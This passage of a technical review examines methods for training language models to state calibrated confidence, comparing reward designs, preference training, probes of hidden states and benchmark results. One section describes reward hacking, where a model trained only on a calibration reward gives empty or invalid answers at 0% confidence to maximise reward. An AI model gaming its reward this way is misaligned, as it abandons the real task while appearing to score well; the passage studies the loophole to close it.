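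Training carried over to other subjects better than the probe did. On medical exam questions, Llama-3-8B's ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11, while the probe's was 0.21. On commonsense questions, training barely changed ECE, from 0.28 to 0.29, but raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64. The probe did worse on both measures, with an ECE of 0.48 and an AUROC of 0.54. Calibration trained into the weights can therefore be at least as robust as a simple external predictor, although neither was reliable on unfamiliar questions.

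The method also worked on questions with several answers, where the model rated each answer separately. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.69. Another table in the paper gives an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.73 for what appears to be the same model and test. A model trained only on single answers reached an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.66, so part of the improvement carried over.

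A practical drawback is that each training run took seven days on a single GPU, even with small models and a memory-saving form of fine-tuning. After training, though, stating the confidence takes only a few extra tokens.

### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues proposed two methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, to counter the reward model's bias towards confident answers. Both aim to favour answers whose stated confidence matches their quality. They are designed for the usual training on human feedback, which does not require an answer key.

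Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C worked well in the tests by Bani-Harouni and colleagues. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.36 with PPO-C, about the same as the 0.35 that Llama-3-8B achieved with a simple prompt. AUROC was 0.53 and 0.54, lower than the original model's 0.59. Accuracy was also lower, at 57% and 53% instead of 63%.

This comparison favours the logarithmic reward because it used checked answers from the same collection as the test. A reward model scores how appropriate the confidence is without access to the correct answer, and its scores may be wrong. PPO-M and PPO-C might still be useful for open-ended requests, which have no answer key.

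### Why a calibration reward can ruin the answers

If a model controls both its answer and its confidence, it can achieve perfect calibration by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* demonstrates this with a model that got 63% of HotpotQA questions right. After further training with only the Brier score as the reward, applied to the whole reply, the model's accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned the highest possible reward.

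The paper's own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a right answer. If the model states confidence r, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (r − c)²

With 90% confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. With 10% confidence, a correct answer gets 0.19 and a wrong one gets −0.01, so the model has no incentive to answer wrongly even at low confidence.

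Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model honestly states r = q. The point for correctness is worth q on average, and the Brier penalty costs q(1 − q). The average reward is therefore

q − q(1 − q) = q²

The average reward rises with q, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. An answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09, while deliberate nonsense stated with 0% confidence gets zero.

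The argument holds only if correctness adds enough to the reward. If a right answer adds only half a point, the average reward is q² − q/2, which is negative for any q below 0.5. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then averages −0.06, so nonsense would score higher.

With the logarithmic score, no finite bonus for correctness fully removes the incentive to answer with nonsense, because the penalty has no limit. With a bonus of 1, an honest answer has a higher expected reward than nonsense only if it has more than about a 65% chance of being right. A bonus of 5 lowers that threshold to about 2%. The incentive would then remain only for questions the model has almost no chance of getting right, although the formal guarantee still fails. Bani-Harouni and colleagues can use the logarithmic score safely because their reward can't change the answer.

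The argument also assumes that the model states its confidence honestly, which it hasn't yet learned to do at the start of training. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states confidence r, the average reward is q² − (r − q)². For an answer with a 40% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 90%, the average is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. The model would earn more by giving nonsense at 0% confidence, which has a reward of 0. It would earn still more by correcting its confidence, but the proof concerns the best final policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

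The researchers tested the logarithmic score on an artificial task in which the model saw up to five random draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the Brier version, the model predicted correctly 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic version, it almost always chose the invalid answer, so its accuracy was zero.

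On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and its ECE was 0.07, compared with 0.03. The loophole therefore need not make a model collapse on realistic questions, but it is easy to close in advance.

### What the combined reward achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. To vary the uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model reasoned, answered, analysed what might be wrong and then stated its confidence.

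The table compares this model with the one trained only for correctness. The separate classifier is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other collections: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
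| The same answers, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets it halved the error to 0.21, which is still high. It beat the classifier in both settings, even though the classifier adds a second large model.

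HotpotQA is an easier test than trivia in one respect, because the model can see from the text that it lacks evidence when a necessary paragraph is missing. Trivia questions without accompanying text offer no such clue, which may partly explain the remaining error on the other collections. Those collections also included maths and science questions, so the improvement there can't all come from noticing missing paragraphs.

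Results on maths were less favourable. After training on maths problems, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths tests, but the classifier's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. A short round of supervised training on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 44% with the extra round and 51% without it.

The researchers read some of the failed answers and found that the model often identified the right answer while reasoning, but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. They raised accuracy to 50% by adding one instruction to the prompt, which told the model not to write arbitrary numbers for non-maths questions. The failures came mostly from a bad formatting habit the model had learned rather than from lost knowledge.

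RLCR also reduced ECE in two other models, compared with the correctness reward. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. On the other datasets, it fell from 0.48 to 0.20 and from 0.29 to 0.17, respectively.

The improvement came mostly from the reward and less from reasoning about uncertainty. When researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

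RLCR also provides some evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and chose among them by a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence in each answer. This was more accurate than an unweighted majority vote. The weights could help only if the model tended to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones to the same question.

If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. They came close to this total on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other datasets. The model sometimes had high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

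### Rewards for "sure" and "unsure"

A simpler approach has the model label each answer "sure" or "unsure". An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, base the reward for this label on agreement between sampled answers. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question ten times and labels each answer.
2. A smaller language model groups the answers by meaning.
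3. An answer in a group of five or more earns a point if its label is "sure". An answer in a smaller group earns a point if its label is "unsure".
4. Separate rewards for correctness and format are added, so that the model can't succeed by repeating one wrong answer.

If seven samples say that a garron is a lizard and three say that it is a horse, the label reward favors "sure" for the "lizard" answers and "unsure" for the "horse" answers. A garron is a horse, so this would reward both confidence in a wrong answer and doubt about a correct one. The label reward therefore trains the model to express how consistently it gives an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be correct.

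An and Xu trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one collection of factual questions and tested them on that collection and three others. They counted "unsure" as declining to answer, and scored how well each trained model kept the original model's right answers and declined to answer where the original was wrong. Their method had the best combined score on each of the three other collections, for both models. For Llama on TriviaQA, it scored 70.8 out of 100, and the next best method scored 65.0. On the collection used for training, a supervised method did better for both models.

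The models also declined many questions they could have answered, so some of their new doubt was unjustified if confidence should match accuracy. On Natural Questions, a collection of Google search queries, Llama answered 37% of questions correctly before training, but after training it answered 22% correctly without declining. On TriviaQA, the figure fell from 68% to 62%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tests another reward that distinguishes only two levels of confidence. It gives 1 point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and half a point for declining, so the model learns only whether its chance of being right is above 50%. When researchers told the model not to decline and asked for a percentage instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. If readers need graded confidence, the reward has to distinguish more than two levels.

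### Preferred and rejected answers

LACIE, an earlier method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, is the most similar to penalising mismatched wording. A speaker model answers questions, and a listener model judges how confident each answer sounds. DPO then trains the speaker to give answers whose apparent confidence matches their correctness. The rejected answers include mismatches, such as a wrong answer that convinces the listener.

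LACIE therefore tests much of the original idea, but with a different loss. Bani-Harouni and colleagues list its ECE on TriviaQA as 0.12 and its AUROC as 0.72. They took these figures from the LACIE paper, so the figures may not be directly comparable with their own results. LACIE did less well in the ConfTuner experiments.

DPO lowers a rejected response's probability using the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. This factor doesn't depend on how rare the rejected response already is, so DPO can keep lowering the probability of a rare response, whereas the unlikelihood loss has little effect on it. This is one way likelihood displacement can occur.

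Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to keep DPO from distorting a model's token probabilities. They tested Qwen3-4B on five multiple-choice datasets. When the model was trained and tested on the same dataset, DPO barely changed average ECE, which was 25.1% before and 25.0% after. When it was trained on MMLU and tested on the other datasets, average ECE was 27.9% with DPO and 25.8% without it. These averages, calculated from their results, only modestly support their claim that DPO harms calibration.

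CATTO adds a calibration term to DPO at every token. If c is the probability of the model's top token and z is an estimate of whether that token is correct, the term is

z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c

The estimate z increases with the gap between the probability of the correct token and that of the most probable incorrect token. Parikh and colleagues show that an ideal version of the term, which uses the actual outcome, is never smaller than ECE. They conclude that reducing the term improves calibration.

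But this ideal version is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which favours overconfidence. Replacing the outcome with z doesn't solve this. With two possible tokens, full confidence still has the lowest average penalty whenever the top token is more likely right than wrong.

The term may also help because Parikh and colleagues apply it to the rejected response too, with z replaced by 1 − z. Where the two responses share their opening words, the two terms always add up to 1, so together they have no effect on those words. Most of the effect must come from where the responses differ. An unlikelihood loss on every token of a rejected response would penalize the shared words too.

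The table shows averages over the five collections. Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning adds a supervised stage after DPO. This stage uses the model's confidence to estimate which answers are right.

| Training | ECE, same collection | Accuracy | ECE, after training on MMLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.0% | 70.0% | 27.9% | 32.1% |
| DPO, then calibration-aware fine-tuning | 22.9% | 69.2% | 28.9% | 31.3% |
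| DPO with CATTO | 21.2% | 70.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |

CATTO did best on both tests, though an ECE above 20% is still poor. After training on MMLU, the models' accuracy was close to guessing on some collections, which makes those results less useful. Calibration-aware fine-tuning took 18 to 39 times as much computation as DPO.

CATTO helped most clearly in choosing between answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each question and picked the one whose label had the highest token probability, average accuracy was 76% with CATTO and 66% with DPO alone. The model's probabilities evidently became better at separating right answers from wrong ones to the same question. A reader wouldn't see this confidence, however, because CATTO doesn't train the model to express it in its text.

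### Whether calibration survives further training

None of these experiments tests whether a model trained to express calibrated confidence stays calibrated when it is then trained on something else. Parikh and colleagues leave repeated rounds of training to future work, but they cite Leng and colleagues' finding that preference training quickly harms calibration even in models that start well calibrated. It isn't clear whether calibration learned from a scoring-rule reward would be harmed less.

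A developer can reduce the risk by training calibration last. Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised training after reinforcement learning, which restored calibrated token probabilities in Qwen3-4B without reducing accuracy. A developer can also reward accuracy and calibration together, as RLCR does, so that the model's confidence adjusts as its answers improve. In one comparison, researchers took a model already trained with the correctness reward and trained only its analysis and confidence. It reached an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The researchers suggest that the earlier training may have made the model's outputs too uniform to be a good starting point.

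## Measurements of released models and their internal states

Released models are still badly overconfident on hard questions. Their hidden states often predict whether an answer is right better than their stated confidence does, so training could teach them to use this information when they state their confidence.

### Calibration on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. Each model states its confidence in each answer. Scale Labs, which publishes the results, reports a root-mean-square calibration error instead of ECE. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. If half the answers have a gap of 0.30 and half a gap of 0.10, ECE is 0.20 and the root-mean-square error is 0.22.

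The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the figures as of 1 May 2026. The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy, is the error each model would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
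| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of the five models, but its calibration error was almost as high as if it had always expressed complete certainty. The errors of GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were about 17 points below the level that constant certainty would have produced.

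The February version of *Humanity's Last Exam* lists GPT-5 Pro with an accuracy of 31.6% and a calibration error of 49%. GPT-5.4 Pro's error was 11 points lower and its accuracy 13 points higher. Getting more answers right at the same stated confidence would reduce the error by about that much, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 Pro was better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence. Calibration error was nearly the same for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (46%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (47%).

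Some of the measured overconfidence may come from errors in the test's official answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's creators partly replicated this finding. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is counted as confidently wrong.

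The results also depend on the questions and the prompt. Scale (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error than earlier models on Humanity's Last Exam. On easy grade-school maths, however, o3 was more underconfident than its predecessors, and a different prompt changed its calibration. Calibration error on one hard test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on everyday questions.

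### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer depends partly on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

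They did this for all four options of each MMLU question and measured confidence in three ways. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | Range across the six | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 7.0 to 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 to 35.4 | 11.2 |
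| Seven levels, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 2.5 to 46.1 | 22.2 |

The effect was largest for confidence expressed in words, the kind that Mielke and colleagues wanted to calibrate. It was smallest in Llama-3.1-70B for both kinds of stated confidence. The pattern was the same for open-ended questions, maths problems and questions about popular misconceptions, with average differences of 8 to 20 points.

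Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer as reliable because it appears to have given that answer itself. They suggest this tendency is stronger than chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, which should have made them more confident in the user's answers. One prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", but this small difference in wording is arguably part of the same effect.

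The researchers attributed all four options to the model, including the three wrong ones, so in most cases the model hadn't chosen the answer itself. The experiment therefore measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model. The question and the answer are identical in both versions, so the extra confidence can't reflect a better reason to believe the answer.

The researchers propose presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the measure. But an overconfident model's ECE would also fall if it lowered its confidence in every option, because only one option in four is right and giving each 25% would result in an ECE of zero. The model's confidences in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as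 its own, and still to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The researchers' plots suggest that the change was partly selective, since some wrong answers got up to 60% confidence as the model's own but near zero as the user's. They don't report AUROC, which would show how selective the change was.

Framing also harms calibration less than post-training does. Average ECE, measured from the probabilities of the answer tokens, was 6% for the pre-trained versions of the six models and 22% for the post-trained versions in a chat. The chat format accounted for less than 3 points of the 16-point difference.

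### Whether hedging phrases have a stable meaning

An unlikelihood loss on wording would have to treat phrases such as "I think" as signs of a particular level of doubt. Liu and Cohan tested whether released models already use them that way. For each phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences containing it. For example, if a model writes "I think" in three sentences, and 9, 7 and 5 out of ten further samples are consistent with them, the internal confidence of "I think" is the average of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which is 0.7.

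They calculated this for 13 models on 11 datasets, counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. They then used each phrase's average to predict the model's intrinsic confidence in new sentences containing that phrase. The table shows the average error of these predictions within a dataset and across datasets. The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' averages divided by their mean. The last column shows how well the ranking of phrases agreed between datasets, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

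| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Spread between phrases | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Over all 13 models, the average error rose from 0.12 within a dataset to 0.20 across datasets. Someone who learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" on trivia could badly misjudge its confidence on another kind of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error across datasets, but its phrases also differed least in the confidence they went with. A model whose phrases all go with nearly the same confidence is easy to predict, but readers learn almost nothing from its hedges.

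Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed high for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of these models seem closer to choosing between confident and doubtful wording than to using a graded vocabulary, which training would largely have to create.

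A model's internal confidence when using a given phrase also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. The correlation was positive for all 13 models and above 0.6 for seven. This suggests that the same hedge accompanies more confident answers on easy material than on hard.

Liu and Cohan compared these averages with cMFG, a measure of faithful calibration. It uses the faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues but weights every level of intrinsic confidence equally, so a model that is nearly always sure can't score well just by never hedging. Across datasets, the correlation between a phrase's internal confidence and cMFG ranged from 0.68 for the smallest Qwen3 model to −0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash. How a model uses its own phrases is therefore a poor guide to whether people will read them correctly.

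### Reading correctness from hidden states

The usual kind of probe, as *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, is very simple. The researchers take the hidden state h at the last token and fit weights w and an offset b so that

probability that the answer is right = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and σ maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Each layer has its own probe, tested on answers not used for fitting. More complex probes did no better.

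Probes trained on a model's internal states usually predict whether its answers are correct better than its stated confidence does. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares the two methods in a Qwen and a Ministral model, using a probe trained only on TriviaQA. The probe had lower calibration error and higher AUROC in every comparison, including on other question datasets. It worked best on layers about 60% to 65% of the way through the model, and on unfamiliar questions it did worse on layers closer to the output. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the Qwen model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.66.

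In a model trained to forecast events, the probe was better calibrated than the stated probabilities but ranked forecasts no better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports an AUROC of about 0.76 for both, but an ECE of 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Stated probabilities above 50% were too high, and forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time. A correction curve fitted to the stated probabilities might have closed much of the calibration gap without access to hidden states, since a probe also learns the right level from labelled answers.

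*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a more severe mismatch. Hidden states clearly showed whether a computation in progress was working from corrupted input, but stated confidence only separated plausible-looking outputs from implausible ones. The paper also warns that reading a state successfully doesn't mean one can predict what the model will do.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examines why Qwen-2.5-7B's stated confidence can fail to match its accuracy. One probe of the model's internal states predicted its accuracy, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The cosine between the probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This suggests that the model computes its stated confidence largely without using what it represents about accuracy.

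The cosine alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, though. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first could make the same predictions as one that reads only the second, even though their weights would be perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular. Comparing the two probes' predictions on new answers would be a more direct test.

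### What calibration training changes inside a model

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* examined a model's internal states before and after calibration training. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to state a confidence p after its answer, with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward written differently, because 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)².

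Training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Average confidence before training was 86.9%, 52 points above accuracy, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap. If the 0.383 covers the same answers as the paper's other figures, it must be too low, and the improvement was probably larger than reported. Training also did more than lower confidence uniformly, since stating 36% for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better) and the trained model scored 0.166.

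The table shows how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

| Stated confidence | Share of wrong answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Above 50%, up to 70% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| Above 30%, up to 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Above 10%, up to 30% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| Up to 10% | 4.7% | 33.2% |

In this breakdown, 35% of wrong answers still had a confidence above 50% after training. Elsewhere, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* gives that share as about 3%, down from 88.5% before training. Both figures nearly match the breakdown's row for confidence above 70%, so they may be based on that cut-off instead.

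Average confidence in right answers fell from about 93% to between 39% and 70%, depending on the dataset. Confidence in wrong answers fell further, from 84% to between 21% and 43%, so the gap between the two grew from about 9 percentage points to between 16 and 36.

To find where this change happened, the researchers used several methods:

- A logit lens applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended with most of the probability on high confidence. After training, many wrong answers moved towards low confidence in the late layers.
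- Principal component analysis reduces each hidden state to the few directions in which the states vary most. After training, the states lined up more neatly from low to high stated confidence.
- A similarity measure called CKA compares how hidden states are arranged relative to one another before and after training. It stayed close to 1, its maximum, in every layer.

The researchers conclude that the original model already had a weak signal of confidence and that training mainly improved how late layers turn it into a number. In a related comparison, a probe on the original model's hidden states flagged 86% of wrong answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were wrong. That is a modest improvement over flagging answers at random, since about 73% of all answers were wrong.

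The projections are weaker evidence. The final hidden state determines which number the model writes, so when the numbers vary more, the final states must also spread out, whatever the cause. CKA can also stay near 1 even if training changes something small but important, such as a single direction that the output step uses. Training changed the model's predictions most per token at the confidence number, but most of the total change was in the much longer reasoning before it.

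Overwriting the hidden state at the confidence number had almost no effect, while overwriting it at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect. This is consistent with the model accumulating evidence about its answer as it reasons and expressing it only at the end. The researchers call the result suggestive because they changed only one position at a time.

Another trained version writes a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, which is closer to a hedge in words. That training changed the late layers' hidden states much more, although the weights changed by a similar amount. The table is calculated from average results on six datasets.

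| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the marker | 46% | 82% |
| Right answers with the marker | 3% | 36% |
| AUROC of the marker | 0.71 | 0.73 |

After training, the marker became much more common after both wrong and right answers, but it distinguished them hardly any better than before. The researchers' reward allowed this outcome, since a right answer with the marker still earned 3.5 of a possible 5 points. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained model often gave no final answer, which counted as wrong.

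### Better reporting or a habit of tone

Calibration training might teach a model to report what its hidden states already contain about its answer, or it might teach a habit of sounding less sure. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration as a kind of consistency between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, which fits the first possibility. If the model learns the habit instead, its description could match its behaviour on familiar questions without using any information about the particular answer.

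Training on a logarithmic reward raised the AUROC of stated confidence from about 0.6 to almost 0.9 on trivia. This is hard to explain as a mere habit of tone, because toning down every number alike would leave AUROC unchanged. But a model could also raise AUROC by learning which questions are hard, and the Llama experiment contains a sign of this. The correlation between stated confidence and the share of sampled answers that were right rose from 0.18 to 0.52, while confidence varied only half as much between different answers to the same question. Stated confidence had become a better indicator of how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, but not clearly of whether a particular answer was right.

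The case that models express confidence out of habit is stronger for wording. Released models mostly distinguish hedging from not hedging, the uncertainty marker spread to many correct answers, and attributing an answer to the model changed its verbal confidence the most. An unlikelihood loss could easily train such a habit, because it can make "Obviously" less likely everywhere even if the model uses no evidence about its answer.

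A causal experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers could fit a probe for correctness on the original model, then push the hidden state along the probe's direction before the model states its confidence. If the push changes the stated confidence much more after calibration training than before, training has connected the stated confidence to the existing signal. If the push makes no difference, the model probably relies on something else, such as the topic. The attention-head method of Li and colleagues shows that such a connection can be made from outside, at least for maths.

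The ownership experiment is easier to run and needs no access to hidden states. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ordinary released models, but the same prompts would work on a model trained for calibration. If the model's stated confidence reflects evidence about the answer, it should be nearly the same whether the answer appears as the model's own or the user's. Training that has only lowered the model's confidence in its own replies should leave its confidence in the user's answers unchanged.
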